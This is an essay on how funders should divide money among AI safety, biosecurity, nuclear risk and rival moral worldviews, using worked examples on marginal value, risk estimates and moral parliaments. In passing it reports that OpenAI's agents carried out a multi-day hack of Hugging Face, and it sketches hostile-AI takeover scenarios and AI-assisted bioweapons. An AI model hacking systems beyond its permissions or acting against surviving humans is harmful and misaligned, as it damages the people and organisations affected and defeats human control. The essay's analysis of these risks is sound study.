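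The simple form of the rule fails when a project has large set-up costs. Suppose a new research centre costs $10 million to establish and then does 3 units of good for each further $1 million, up to a total budget of $20 million, while ordinary grants do 1 unit per $1 million. The first dollar achieves nothing, so a funder who looks only one dollar ahead will never start. With $12 million the centre does 6 units of good, half what ordinary grants would do with the same money. With $20 million it does 30, half as much again as ordinary grants. The two are equal at $15 million, so a funder should either spend more than that on the centre or not fund it at all. Equalising marginal values makes sense only among projects whose total budget does more good than it would if spent on ordinary grants.

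Returns can keep increasing long after investment begins. Donny Feng gives the example of solar energy, where more investment lowers costs, which speeds adoption and makes further investment more effective. In such a field, heavy spending by others may be a reason to invest too.

Coefficient Giving has made grants of this kind. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a side project run by students, which became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a programme that trains new AI safety researchers. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each of around 100 people, and says over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Coefficient also says many of its best grants were far above its bar, but only after its staff had recruited a founder or helped to create the organisation. These successes were chosen with hindsight, so a fair estimate of the return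 on such bets would also count the small grants that led nowhere.

Creating organisations takes up a lot of grantmakers' time, so the rule has to cover staff hours as well as money. Suppose two grants each take 50 hours to investigate. One costs $1 million and does 10 units of good, and the other costs $10 million and does 40. The small grant does more good per dollar, but the large one does four times as much per hour. A funder with plenty of money and too few staff should choose the large one. This may help explain why most of the catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million that Coefficient Giving had made by September 2026 dated from that year.

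### Work that depends on other work

The good done by spending in one area often depends on spending in another, a complication left out so far. Suppose a new test catches 50% of the dangerous AI models it is used on, but developers use it on only 10% of the models they release, so it catches 5% of all dangerous models. Research that lets the test catch 60% of the dangerous models it is used on would raise the overall share to 6%, while a law or campaign that doubles its use would raise it to 10%. If no developer uses the test now, improving it helps only if some adopt it later.

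Dependence between areas doesn't by itself change the best division. Suppose the good done is x³ × y, where x and y are total spending on A and B. Neither area then achieves anything without the other. The best totals are still three to one, because the division that maximises a product also maximises its logarithm, which is 3 ln(x) + ln(y), the same formula as in the worked example. But the value of a dollar in A now rises with spending on B, so a funder can't judge the two areas separately.

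Bottlenecks change how resources should be divided. If each research team needs a senior leader and $2 million of compute, and there are only ten leaders, compute beyond $20 million adds nothing. The next dollar should go to finding or training an eleventh leader, even if compute has done more good in the past.

The bottleneck in AI safety seems to have moved several times. When Coefficient began funding the field in 2015, it found too few skilled people and too little clarity about what to do. By early 2025 it thought the main constraints on technical work were funding and talent, and no longer a lack of useful lines of research. The grantmaker EA Funds launched its Transformative AI Fund in 2026, betting that a lot of money will soon arrive and that the field has too few organisations to use it.

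Some research has been put to use quickly. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) mentions two tests the organization funded, Cybench for cyberattack skills and LAB-Bench for biological risks, which evaluators now use before companies release new models. Developers and government institutes already wanted such tests. They would be less willing to adopt a method that makes a model slower or less useful, and funding one may do little without money for policy or for persuading developers.

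### Work that may do harm

Some projects have a negative marginal value, and for those the right amount is zero, however neglected they are. The harder cases are projects that could turn out either way. Suppose a campaign for an AI law has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of provoking a backlash that does 12 units of harm. Its expected value is 6 − 4.8 = 1.2 units. A funder who ignores the backlash will value it at 6, five times too high. (Funders who are averse to risk may want to give the harm extra weight.)

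Berger describes a possible real example. An organised lobby against AI safety regulation emerged in 2024, and some thoughtful opponents seem to have mobilised against the original version of a California bill. He wonders whether safety advocates overstepped, but finds it hard to say how much of the opposition was inevitable.

Grants to AI developers carry a similar risk. *A genealogy of AI safety* lists a $30 million grant from Coefficient to OpenAI in 2017. OpenAI later became a leading developer, so the grant may have sped up the technology whose dangers Coefficient wanted to reduce.

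In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund set up a panel of nine outside organisations to advise on grants whose overall effect people dispute. According to Manifund, the fund asked them to review 30 to 35 proposals and answer "positive" or "negative", or abstain. The panel can't block a grant, but a second opinion is especially useful when a mistake could mean funding something harmful.

### Why the top estimate is probably too high

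When a funder ranks many proposals by estimated value and picks the top one, that proposal is probably better than average, but error has probably also inflated its estimate. Its true value is therefore likely to be closer to the average than the estimate is, an effect known as regression toward the mean.

If true values and errors both follow a bell curve, the best guess after seeing an estimate is

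m + k × (estimate − m), where k = s² / (s² + e²)

Here m is the average value of comparable proposals, s is the standard deviation of their true values, and e is the standard deviation of the error in the estimate. A larger e makes k smaller, so the funder should move the estimate further toward the average.

Suppose comparable grants do 10 units of good per $1 million on average, with s = 3. A speculative proposal has an estimate of 25 and an error of 6, which makes k 0.2 and the best guess 13. A well-studied proposal has an estimate of 16 but an error of 1.5, which makes k 0.8 and the best guess 14.8. The well-studied proposal is the better choice, although its estimate is much lower.

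The same correction can change the best way to divide a budget. If it lowered A's weight in the worked example from 3 to 2, the newcomer should give A $6.7 million instead of $20 million.

Funders need not dismiss every extraordinary estimate, however. Cotton-Barratt (2016) discusses heavy-tailed distributions, in which a few options are far better than the rest. If grants are like that, a very high estimate is more likely to be right than the bell curve implies. For AI safety, s and e are guesses too, since few grants have measurable results. It may be better to learn more, for instance by starting with a small grant and expanding it if the work goes well.

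### Dividing one AI safety budget

A funder of AI safety has to divide money among technical research, security, policy and training people. Coefficient's giving to technical safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, which raised its share of Coefficient's total for technical research, security and training from about 27% to 45%. Giving to the other areas in that total grew from $122 million to $194 million. Policy isn't listed in the totals, and the figures come from separate publications that may define the categories differently.

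Figures for the whole field are much rougher. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts $764 million of itemised grants from 2005 to mid-2026. About $326 million of that went to "field-building", which includes training, general funds and a large British government programme. Another $97 million went to evaluations, which test what AI models can do and how they behave. In 2023, governance received $18.4 million and technical safety $24.6 million. The record is clearly incomplete, since its total for two decades is less than Coefficient alone expects to commit in 2026.

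These figures show where money went, but not what the next dollar would achieve. The following table uses invented numbers to show how the rule would divide a new budget of $200 million, again assuming logarithmic returns.

| Kind of work | Others spend | Weight | Best gift | If technical research becomes twice as tractable | If policy groups can use only $30m more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | $300m | 40 | $20m | $131m | $45m |
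| Security | $40m | 15 | $80m | $41m | $89m |
| Policy | $80m | 20 | $80m | $28m | $30m |
| Training people | $180m | 25 | $20m | $0 | $36m |

Technical research has the largest weight but gets only $20 million at first, because others already fund it well. If it becomes twice as tractable, the best amount to give it rises more than sixfold. Training gets nothing in that case because the calculation treats the four kinds of work as independent. In reality, better opportunities for research would also make training researchers more valuable.

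Coefficient missed roughly this kind of change in 2024. Berger wrote that its technical spending that year had been "too slow" and that it was now catching up. One reason was difficulty hiring senior staff. The other was disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants, which made Coefficient slow to see that better AI models were raising the returns. Researchers could increasingly test predicted dangers on real systems instead of reasoning about imaginary ones. Coefficient had in effect used the average return on past grants to estimate the return on additional spending.

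The wrong split in 2024 may have been about as bad as losing 7% of the budget, or $12 million. This rough estimate assumes that returns are logarithmic, that Coefficient was the only funder and that its 2025 split would already have been right in 2024. On these assumptions, technical research should have received $75 million of that year's $168 million. It received only $46 million, so its last dollar did about twice as much good as the last dollar elsewhere. The total loss was still modest because the money that went elsewhere did some good, which suggests that a funder can get the weights moderately wrong without wasting much. Coefficient would have lost more if its total spending was also too low, and Berger complained about the rate of spending as well as the split.

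Berger thinks Coefficient was probably also too slow to hire dedicated staff for information security, which had no clear owner there for several years. Private investors fund some security work, including about $219 million of venture capital that *A genealogy of AI safety* lists for four AI security companies. But companies sell what customers will buy, and protecting society from a stolen model is worth far more than any one customer would pay. Philanthropic money should achieve the most in the parts of security that have no paying customer.

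The value of training newcomers depends on whether they can find useful work afterwards. Kairos, which brings new people into AI safety, raised $50 million from Coefficient for two years and plans to double its staff within six months, after doubling it in the previous six. Coefficient says the field has more promising projects than people to work on them, which favours more training. If the main constraint becomes a shortage of senior researchers to supervise newcomers, the marginal value of another introductory course will fall.

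Some donors think policy advocacy should get the next dollar because it receives much less money than research. American tax law contributes to this gap, since donors can deduct gifts to charities that do little lobbying but not gifts to groups that lobby freely. Lower funding would be a sufficient reason to favor advocacy only if it were about as tractable as research, and its tractability changes quickly. Berger saw less political appetite for AI safety in 2024 than in 2023. By October 2025, Coefficient thought progress in AI had increased the appetite for advocacy.

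The source of money also affects how useful it is for policy work. Conservative groups, for example, benefit from recognisably conservative donors, and European groups from European ones. Many organisations also don't want a single funder to provide most of their budget, so a dollar from someone else can allow them to accept another from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Coefficient estimates that, partly for these reasons, it can usually offer outside donors grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant.

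If returns are logarithmic, those opportunities have only a fifth to a half of the money they would need to bring their marginal value down to Good Ventures' level. The estimate is probably somewhat too high, since Coefficient picked the best options and published the figure to attract donors. But the obstacles behind it are real, and Good Ventures can't remove them by reallocating its own money.

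## Dividing money among AI, pandemics, nuclear war and general resilience

To equalise marginal value across risks, a funder has to compare the chances of an AI disaster, an engineered pandemic and a nuclear war. None has happened on a scale that threatened humanity's survival, so every estimate of these chances is a judgement. Estimates of the same risk can differ by a factor of several hundred.

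### How large each risk is

The estimates Shulman and Thornley borrow from Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) are his own best guesses. For nuclear weapons, they use his 5% chance of a full-scale war, but he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at only 1 in 1,000, which implies that about one such war in fifty would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. He offers the figures only to show the right order of magnitude, as *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* points out.

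In his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord judged that nuclear risk had risen and climate risk had fallen since his book, but not by enough to change his rounded estimates. He had rated the risk from nuclear war low because scientists know of no way for current arsenals to cause extinction, but by 2024 he expected those arsenals to grow.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute took a more formal approach with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over a year or two. Over several months, they made forecasts, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so the organisers paid bonuses for predicting what other participants would say. The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster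 1%, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

Newer surveys mostly cover one risk at a time. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Jones draws on, the median answer to one question about extinction or severe disempowerment was 5%. The mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high numbers. Open Nuclear Network's *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* reports that in 2024, experts put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 at 5% and superforecasters put it at 1%. According to Harvard Kennedy School, a catastrophe was defined as at least 10 million deaths.

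| Who estimated | What counts | AI | Engineered pandemics | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 10% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Tournament experts in each field, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 3% | – | 0.55% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | – | 4% |
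| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% | – | – |
| Nuclear experts, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths by 2045 | – | – | 5% |

Part of the gap between Ord's estimates and the superforecasters' comes from definitions. Ord's definition includes machines taking permanent control of a surviving humanity, which falls outside the tournament's extinction question. This difference can't explain much of the gap for engineered pandemics, where Ord's estimate is more than 300 times the superforecasters'.

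Even for nuclear war, the risk with the longest history, forecasts are inconsistent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* reports that superforecasters in the tournament gave a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill over 10% of humanity, or around 800 million people, by 2050. Two years later, another panel of superforecasters gave a 1% chance of a nuclear event killing at least 10 million people by 2045. The second probability should be much higher because the death threshold is so much lower, and five fewer years can't account for the difference.

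Risk estimates also depend heavily on how a question is worded and who answers it. In the tournament organisers' survey of the public, people who answered in odds gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. The organisers' staff expect a smaller effect among forecasters who are used to probabilities. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement has long treated AI as a priority. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that the AI experts who know least about safety research worry least. Reading that research may raise people's concern, or worried people may be more likely to read it.

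In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the same question that a survey had asked AI researchers. The median answer was 10%, and nine in ten answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models were trained on much the same human writing, including the debate over Ord's figure, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

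It would help to know which group to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines 38 of the tournament's short-run questions whose answers are now known. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems achieved on four benchmarks, and AI experts had given 24.6%. But across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy did not correlate with views on long-run risk.

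The AI results are still a reason to raise the superforecasters' estimate of AI risk somewhat. In a closing survey, the superforecasters who took part gave a median of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100, but more than four times that, 1%, if AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070. The higher figure is still only a tenth of Ord's estimate for existential catastrophe.

### What a division can rest on

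The best way to divide a fixed budget depends on the ratios between the risks, not their absolute size. If every estimate fell to a tenth of its value, the best total budget might shrink, but the best split would stay the same. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for biological and nuclear risks, so some of their disagreement comes from differences in general pessimism, which cancel out of the ratios and don't affect the split.

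If returns are logarithmic and all the risks are equally tractable, total spending on each risk should be proportional to its size. The estimates above then give these shares:

| Estimates used | AI | Engineered pandemics | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe | 74% | 25% | 1% |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 82% | 2% | 16% |
| Superforecasters, over 10% of humanity dies (AI and nuclear only) | 35% | – | 65% |

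Ord's estimate of AI risk is 26 times the superforecasters', but AI's share of the money is about the same under either set of estimates. The choice between them matters far more for how to divide the rest between pandemics and nuclear war. A funder who gives equal weight to every disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity, including extinction, should want more total spending on reducing nuclear risk than on reducing AI risk.

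The tournament's participants made a similar distinction when asked to divide money. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest part of an extra $10,000. But when superforecasters in the closing survey imagined dividing $50 billion in a world that was not yet spending anything on these risks, they put nuclear weapons ahead of AI. They probably saw AI as the more neglected problem in 2022. Funding for AI safety has since grown several times over, so their answer about the extra $10,000 may be out of date.

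### How one risk changes the value of reducing another

Humanity has to survive every risk, so the benefit of reducing one depends on the size of the others. Suppose there are two independent risks, one of 50% and one of 10%. The chance of surviving both is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%. Cutting the larger risk by one percentage point raises that chance to 45.9%. Cutting the smaller risk by one point raises it only to 45.5%, because half the time the larger risk destroys the world anyway.

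Suppose there are two independent risks, one of 50% and one of 10%. If reducing either risk by one percentage point costs the same, a funder should put all the money into the larger one until it has fallen to 10%, and then reduce both equally. The case for starting with the larger risk is even stronger if a given sum reduces either risk by the same proportion. Halving the 50% risk raises the chance of survival by 22.5 percentage points, nine times as much as halving the 10% risk.

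Cost can reverse this. The smaller risk is the better target whenever reducing it by one percentage point costs less than five-ninths as much as reducing the larger risk by one point. For example, if a one-point reduction costs $100 million for the larger risk and $40 million for the smaller, spending $100 million on the larger risk adds 0.9 points to the chance of survival, while spending it on the smaller adds 1.25.

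The interaction hardly matters at lower levels of risk. On Ord's figures, cutting AI risk by one percentage point raises the chance of survival by 0.97 points, and cutting pandemic risk by one point raises it by 0.9. The interaction becomes important if the chance of an AI disaster is above 50%. Work on pandemics or nuclear war then loses more than half its long-run value, and each success in AI safety restores some of it.

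### Prevention, response and resilience

A funder also has to choose the point at which to stop a disaster. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of defence. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. Extinction requires all three to fail, so its probability is

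p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that a catastrophe starts, g is the chance that it then becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction.

Suppose c is 10%, g is 20% and e is 5%, which makes p 0.1%. Halving any one of the three halves p. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors therefore advise funders to ask which one they can halve most often with the money they have. A chance close to 100% is usually hard to halve. For example, a large asteroid impact would cause global damage almost at once, so g is close to 100%, and money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food rather than to response.

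If each doubling of the money spent on a layer of defense halves that layer's chance of failure, the rule of equal marginal value gives a specific split. Suppose the world already spends $100 million on prevention, $40 million on response and $10 million on resilience.

| New money | To prevention | To response | To resilience | Extinction risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.1% |
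| $30m | $0 | $0 | $30m | 0.025% |
| $150m | $0 | $60m | $90m | 0.004% |
| $300m | $50m | $110m | $140m | 0.001% |

A funder with a small budget should spend it all on the layer with the least money. Only a funder with more than $150 million should pay for all three layers. This fits the paper's conclusion that defence in depth is best only when the budget is fairly large. Real spending would reduce the risk far less than in the table, but the split stays the same as long as returns diminish in the same way in each layer.

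The layers are interchangeable only for someone who cares only about extinction. Suppose a contained catastrophe kills 10 million people, a global one 1 billion and extinction 8 billion. With the same three chances as before, halving c saves about 14 million lives on average and halving e saves 3.5 million, because halving c also prevents the lesser disasters. If extinction counts a hundred times as much because of the generations it would prevent, the benefits of halving c and halving e are within 3% of each other. A funder who cares mainly about people alive today should therefore spend more on prevention and response than the formula for p suggests.

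The best layer of defence differs from risk to risk. An epidemic grows exponentially, so early detection and a quick response achieve a lot. A nuclear war can go from a few decisions to global damage in one step, which leaves little time to respond, but people could survive the famine that followed if they had food.

A hostile AI is the hardest case for the later layers, because it could anticipate survivors' plans and act against them. Killing everyone would still be difficult. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that an AI able to wreck global institutions would need some further means of reaching every survivor. But scattered survivors might never regain control of their future, which would also be an existential catastrophe. This favours spending most of the money for AI risk on prevention.

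Responding to incidents caused by weaker AI systems is still worth funding. According to Coefficient Giving, OpenAI's agents carried out a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research helped investigate it. People had time to study that failure and act on it, which they might not have with a more capable system.

### Measures that work against several risks

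The three-layer model doesn't specify how to divide money between risks, and it doesn't account for how the risks affect one another. The most important of these effects may be that AI makes pathogens easier to create. Ord expects that few people want to start a catastrophic pandemic, but that language models will increase the number who could. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports predictions that models able to help develop catastrophic bioweapons will arrive within a few years.

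This raises the value of biosecurity. Suppose cleaner indoor air and earlier detection would stop half of all engineered pandemics. If the chance of one is 2%, these measures remove one percentage point of risk. If AI doubles the chance to 4%, they remove two points for the same money. These measures also work regardless of who made the pathogen or with what tools, while a safeguard in one company's model doesn't stop people who use another model.

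Ord particularly favours air filtration, germicidal ultraviolet light and metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and can reveal an unknown virus. These technologies work against new pathogens as well as known ones, require little change in people's behaviour, and reduce colds and flu in the meantime. They would do less against an AI that was trying to kill people, since it could choose another method.

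Food reserves and shelters protect against more kinds of disaster, but not equally well against each. Stored food helps after a nuclear war or an asteroid strike that darkens the sky. Isolated, self-sufficient shelters might protect some people from a pandemic. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors cite an argument that new shelters would add little, because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide much of the same protection. Neither food nor shelters would help much against a hostile AI.

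Suppose a resilience programme removes half of the existential risk from nuclear war, a twentieth of the risk from engineered pandemics and a thousandth of the risk from AI. An AI safety programme with the same cost removes 3% of AI risk and affects nothing else. On Ord's figures, the resilience programme removes 0.23 percentage points of risk, mostly through its small effect on pandemics, and the AI programme removes 0.30. On the superforecasters' extinction figures, the resilience programme removes 0.038 points and the AI programme 0.011. The better choice depends on whose estimates the funder believes, even though both sources rank AI as the largest risk.

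### How funders divide the money

Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to AI safety and $65 million to biosecurity in 2025, a split of 84% to 16% that was almost the same as in 2024. At the pace of the first eight months of 2026, AI funding would exceed $1 billion for the year and biosecurity funding would reach around $225 million, making AI's share about 82%. AI funding has roughly tripled since 2025, but biosecurity funding has grown at least as fast.

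Nuclear work receives far less philanthropic money. The MacArthur Foundation used to provide about 45% of the field's funding, and its withdrawal forced experts to look for other careers, according to Ord. Longview has since helped launch a $10 million Nuclear Consortium to revive nuclear philanthropy, and it started 2026 with four nuclear grantmakers and six for AI. In August 2026, Coefficient committed an average of more than $10 million a day to AI. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* lists three nuclear grants for October 2026, of $100,000, $80,000 and $70,000. The largest pays for talks on the nuclear dangers of AI, so it is partly AI work.

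Coefficient's ratio of AI to biosecurity spending, about five to one, is between Ord's three to one and the superforecasters' 38 to one. Its announcement gives no figure for nuclear risk. If Coefficient divided about $1.2 billion among all three risks in proportion to Ord's estimates, nuclear work would get about $9 million, compared with nearly $200 million using the superforecasters' extinction estimates. Both figures are only rough guides, because the ratios apply to everyone's spending, including that of governments, which already pay for arms control, diplomacy and public health.

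### Whether AI should get so much

The best argument for a large AI share is that people who disagree about almost everything else rank AI as the largest threat to humanity's survival. The superforecasters rank it first despite being sceptical about AI risk. Forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus also rank it first. In March 2026 they gave a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about three percentage points, according to Growiec and Prettner. An AI takeover may also leave no later chance to recover, whereas people have fallback defences against pandemics and nuclear winter. And safer AI reduces other risks, for instance if models refuse to help make weapons.

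However, the estimates for AI are the least certain of the three, so a careful funder should adjust them furthest toward the average. The tournament gives some support for this adjustment. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme long-range forecasts, though not short-range ones, and overestimated how worried others were. But the superforecasters' record on AI progress suggests that they erred in the opposite direction, so it isn't clear that the adjustment should lower AI's share by much.

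AI safety may also be less tractable. In the 2024 nuclear survey, participants thought that six policies would together halve the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, according to Open Nuclear Network. The policies included a crisis communications network and reviews of the safeguards against accidental launch. Halving the experts' 5% risk would save at least 250,000 lives on average. Governments would have to adopt the policies, so donors can only make adoption more likely. If $50 million of advocacy raised the chance of adoption by one percentage point, it would save at least 2,500 lives on average, at no more than $20,000 each. Nobody knows whether advocacy would achieve that, but AI safety funders have no comparable list of policies that experts expect to halve the risk.

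Diminishing returns strengthen the case for moving some money out of AI. Suppose private funders spend $50 million a year on nuclear risk, and Coefficient doubles that by moving $50 million, or 5%, from its $1 billion AI budget. If returns are logarithmic and the two fields are equally tractable, the superforecasters' extinction estimates imply a gain about 2.6 times the loss. Ord's estimates imply a loss about seven times the gain, so the move would make sense only if nuclear work were at least seven times as tractable as AI work.

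## Allocating under moral disagreement and aversion to risk

Funders spread money across causes because returns diminish, because they are unsure what to value, or because they dislike risk. These reasons are easy to confuse, but the differences between them become clear when returns are constant, meaning that the last dollar does as much good as the first.

Suppose a funder has $100 million. Each $1 million saves 10 lives if spent on pandemic work and 12 if spent on AI work, however much either receives. Giving everything to AI work saves 1,200 people and an even split saves 1,100, so a funder who cares only about the number of lives saved has no reason to split.

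Suppose pandemic work mainly protects people alive today, AI work mainly protects future generations, and a funder finds it equally plausible that either group should come first. If the two views can't be compared on a common scale, the funder has no total to maximise, and an even split gives each view half of what it could have had. If they can, the funder can average over the two views, and with constant returns the average is highest when one cause gets all the money. Uncertainty about values therefore favours splitting only if the funder doubts that the views are comparable or thinks each is entitled to a share of the money.

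Aversion to risk can justify splitting money between projects even when doing so saves no more lives on average. Suppose two projects each have an independent 50% chance of success, and a successful one saves 20 lives per $1 million. Spending $100 million on one project gives an even chance of saving 2,000 people or nobody. Splitting the money evenly still saves 1,000 on average, but the chance of saving nobody falls to 25%. *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* argues that ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown probabilities, can also justify splitting. If exactly one of two rival theories of AI safety is right and nobody can say how likely each is, dividing the money evenly between them ensures that half goes to the right one.

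### Worldview diversification

Worldview diversification means dividing a budget among several plausible sets of values and beliefs, instead of giving all of it to the most favoured one. Karnofsky made the case for it in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) at Open Philanthropy, which he co-founded and is now called Coefficient Giving. He uses "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. It can combine moral views, such as how much chickens matter, with beliefs about facts and about how far to trust speculative calculations.

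Karnofsky starts with a reason not to diversify. He estimated that campaigns against caging hens bought the equivalent of a year of hen life for about one cent, while the best malaria charity saved a year of human life for about $100. If the two kinds of year matter equally, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar. If a human year matters 100 times as much, the campaigns still do 100 times as much good, and if hens don't matter, they do none. It would be quite a coincidence if the two were equally good, so a funder who knew the right worldview would probably find one far better than the other.

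His case for diversifying anyway has two premises:

- Several worldviews might turn out to be the best one to act on, even without new evidence, if people reasoned better about what they already know. Some people would bet on the far future even if they were 99% sure that the arguments for doing so were wrong, because so much is at stake if they are right. Karnofsky instead regards the leading worldviews as roughly similar in expected value.
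- Returns within a worldview diminish steeply. Beyond tens of millions of dollars a year for a cause such as AI risk, he guesses that ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good.

One of his arguments treats worldviews as guesses about how to do the most good. Suppose there are ten, and a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good under the best one and 1 unit under each of the others. An even split then does 5 + 9 = 14 units. Giving everything to the best does only 10, assuming that ten times the money doubles the good it does. Under that assumption, the even split does more good as long as the best worldview is less than nine times as good as each of the others.

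This is the rule of equal marginal value again, but an even split isn't the best way to apply it. If returns diminish at the same rate at every scale, the best worldview should get 53% of the money and the others about 5% each, which yields nearly 16 units.

Karnofsky's other main argument treats worldviews as people whose values can't be compared, and who negotiate behind a veil of ignorance, before anyone knows who will be rich. They might agree that whoever gets the money will fund each person's favourite cause up to the point of diminishing returns. With ten people, each can expect 1 unit of good for their own cause under this deal. Without it, each can expect only 0.2 units, from a one-in-ten chance of 2 units. This argument also depends on diminishing returns. If returns were constant, the rich person could do 10 units of good for their own cause, so everyone would expect 1 unit with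 or without the deal, and only people who disliked risk would still want it.

Diversification also has practical benefits. Staff who know several causes can expand one quickly if their views change, and causes with fast results help a funder check its judgement. Karnofsky recommends diversification only to large funders.

Coefficient Giving now justifies splitting its money among worldviews mainly by claiming that values can't be compared. Its *Worldview Diversification* lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals. The organisation divides money among them largely by how credible it finds each, and accepts that it will therefore "fail to maximize impact by any single standard".

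The choice affects large sums. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, and its commitments to AI safety and biosecurity that year were equivalent to about two-fifths of that. In 2026 it expanded both programmes and also committed $1 billion to the recommendations of GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities.

### Fixed budgets and missed trades

Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, criticises a scheme in which each cause gets the same amount every year. Suppose one budget is for global health and another is for reducing catastrophic risk, measured in some small unit. The opportunities change from year to year:

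| | Another $1m for health | Another $1m for risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | Saves 200 lives | Removes 1 unit of risk |
| Year 2 | Saves 100 lives | Removes 3 units of risk |

If the funder moves $1 million from risk reduction to health in year 1 and does the reverse in year 2, it saves 100 more lives and removes 2 more units of risk than it would with fixed budgets. Both causes gain with no extra spending. The fixed budgets also imply that a unit of risk reduction is worth about 200 lives in year 1 and 33 in year 2, although the funder's values haven't changed.

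Sempere would prefer funders to estimate how much they value each kind of outcome and then equalise marginal value across causes and years. He thinks better estimates would cost less than $10 million, which is little for a foundation with tens of billions. Trades between worldviews could also fix the problem, but he dislikes that the exchange rate would then depend on who bargains best.

Commenters under Sempere's post defended separate budgets. Richard Ngo pointed out that a single worldview with a fixed annual budget has the same problem and can solve it by borrowing from its future budget. In the example, if the health budget spends $1 million of its year 2 money in year 1 and the risk budget saves $1 million for year 2, the gains are the same as from trading.

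Ngo supports some trade too, but he worries about loans that are never repaid. If people who fear AI become more alarmed every year, they could keep borrowing from the farm animal budget. Separate budgets are supposed to protect other causes in case that alarm is mistaken.

Michael St Jules replied that Sempere's alternative assumes a common scale of value, which is the point in dispute. He would also base budgets on values rather than causes. Sempere had imagined a fund for animals that spends everything on the last surviving koala, but a fund that values both animals and people would help people instead.

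Karthik Tadepalli raised the practical problem that organisations struggle to grow if funding for their field swings from $100 million to $20 million to $300 million. Sempere suggested rebalancing every few years.

This is a good objection to rigid annual budgets. But it doesn't show that a funder needs a single scale of value, because borrowing and voluntary trades can achieve the gains without one. Those gains also depend on good estimates, and Sempere himself calls estimation for speculative long-term causes "very rudimentary".

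### A moral parliament

Trade between worldviews requires rules for how much bargaining power each one has. One proposal is a moral parliament, which Bostrom (2009) sketched as a metaphor. Each moral theory gets delegates in an imaginary assembly, in proportion to how likely the decision-maker thinks the theory is to be true. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) proposes that the delegates negotiate and then vote, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. A majority then has a reason to bargain with a minority, since the minority might win.

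Suppose a funder with $100 million is 60% confident that only people alive today matter and 40% confident that future generations matter most. Ordinary pandemic preparedness does the most good on the first view, and alignment research does the most on the second. For simplicity, each of these programmes does no good on the other view, and returns are constant. A third programme, defences against pathogens designed with AI, does 80% as much good on each view as that view's best programme.

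| Method | How it decides | Where the $100m goes |
|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Follow the most likely theory | Pandemic preparedness |
| My Favourite Option | Choose the option most likely to be right | Pandemic preparedness |
| Maximise expected choiceworthiness | Average each option's value over the theories, weighted by confidence in each | Depends on the exchange rate between theories |
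| Fixed budgets | Divide by confidence in each theory | $60m to pandemics, $40m to alignment |
| Parliament without bargaining | Vote, then draw lots | 60% chance all to pandemics, 40% chance all to alignment |
| Parliament with bargaining | Negotiate before the vote | Defences against AI-designed pathogens |

The delegates should agree on the shared programme because it gives each side 80% of what it could achieve with the whole budget. Without a deal, one side can expect 60% and the other 40%. Under fixed budgets, both sides would gain in this way only if the people in charge of the budgets also negotiated.

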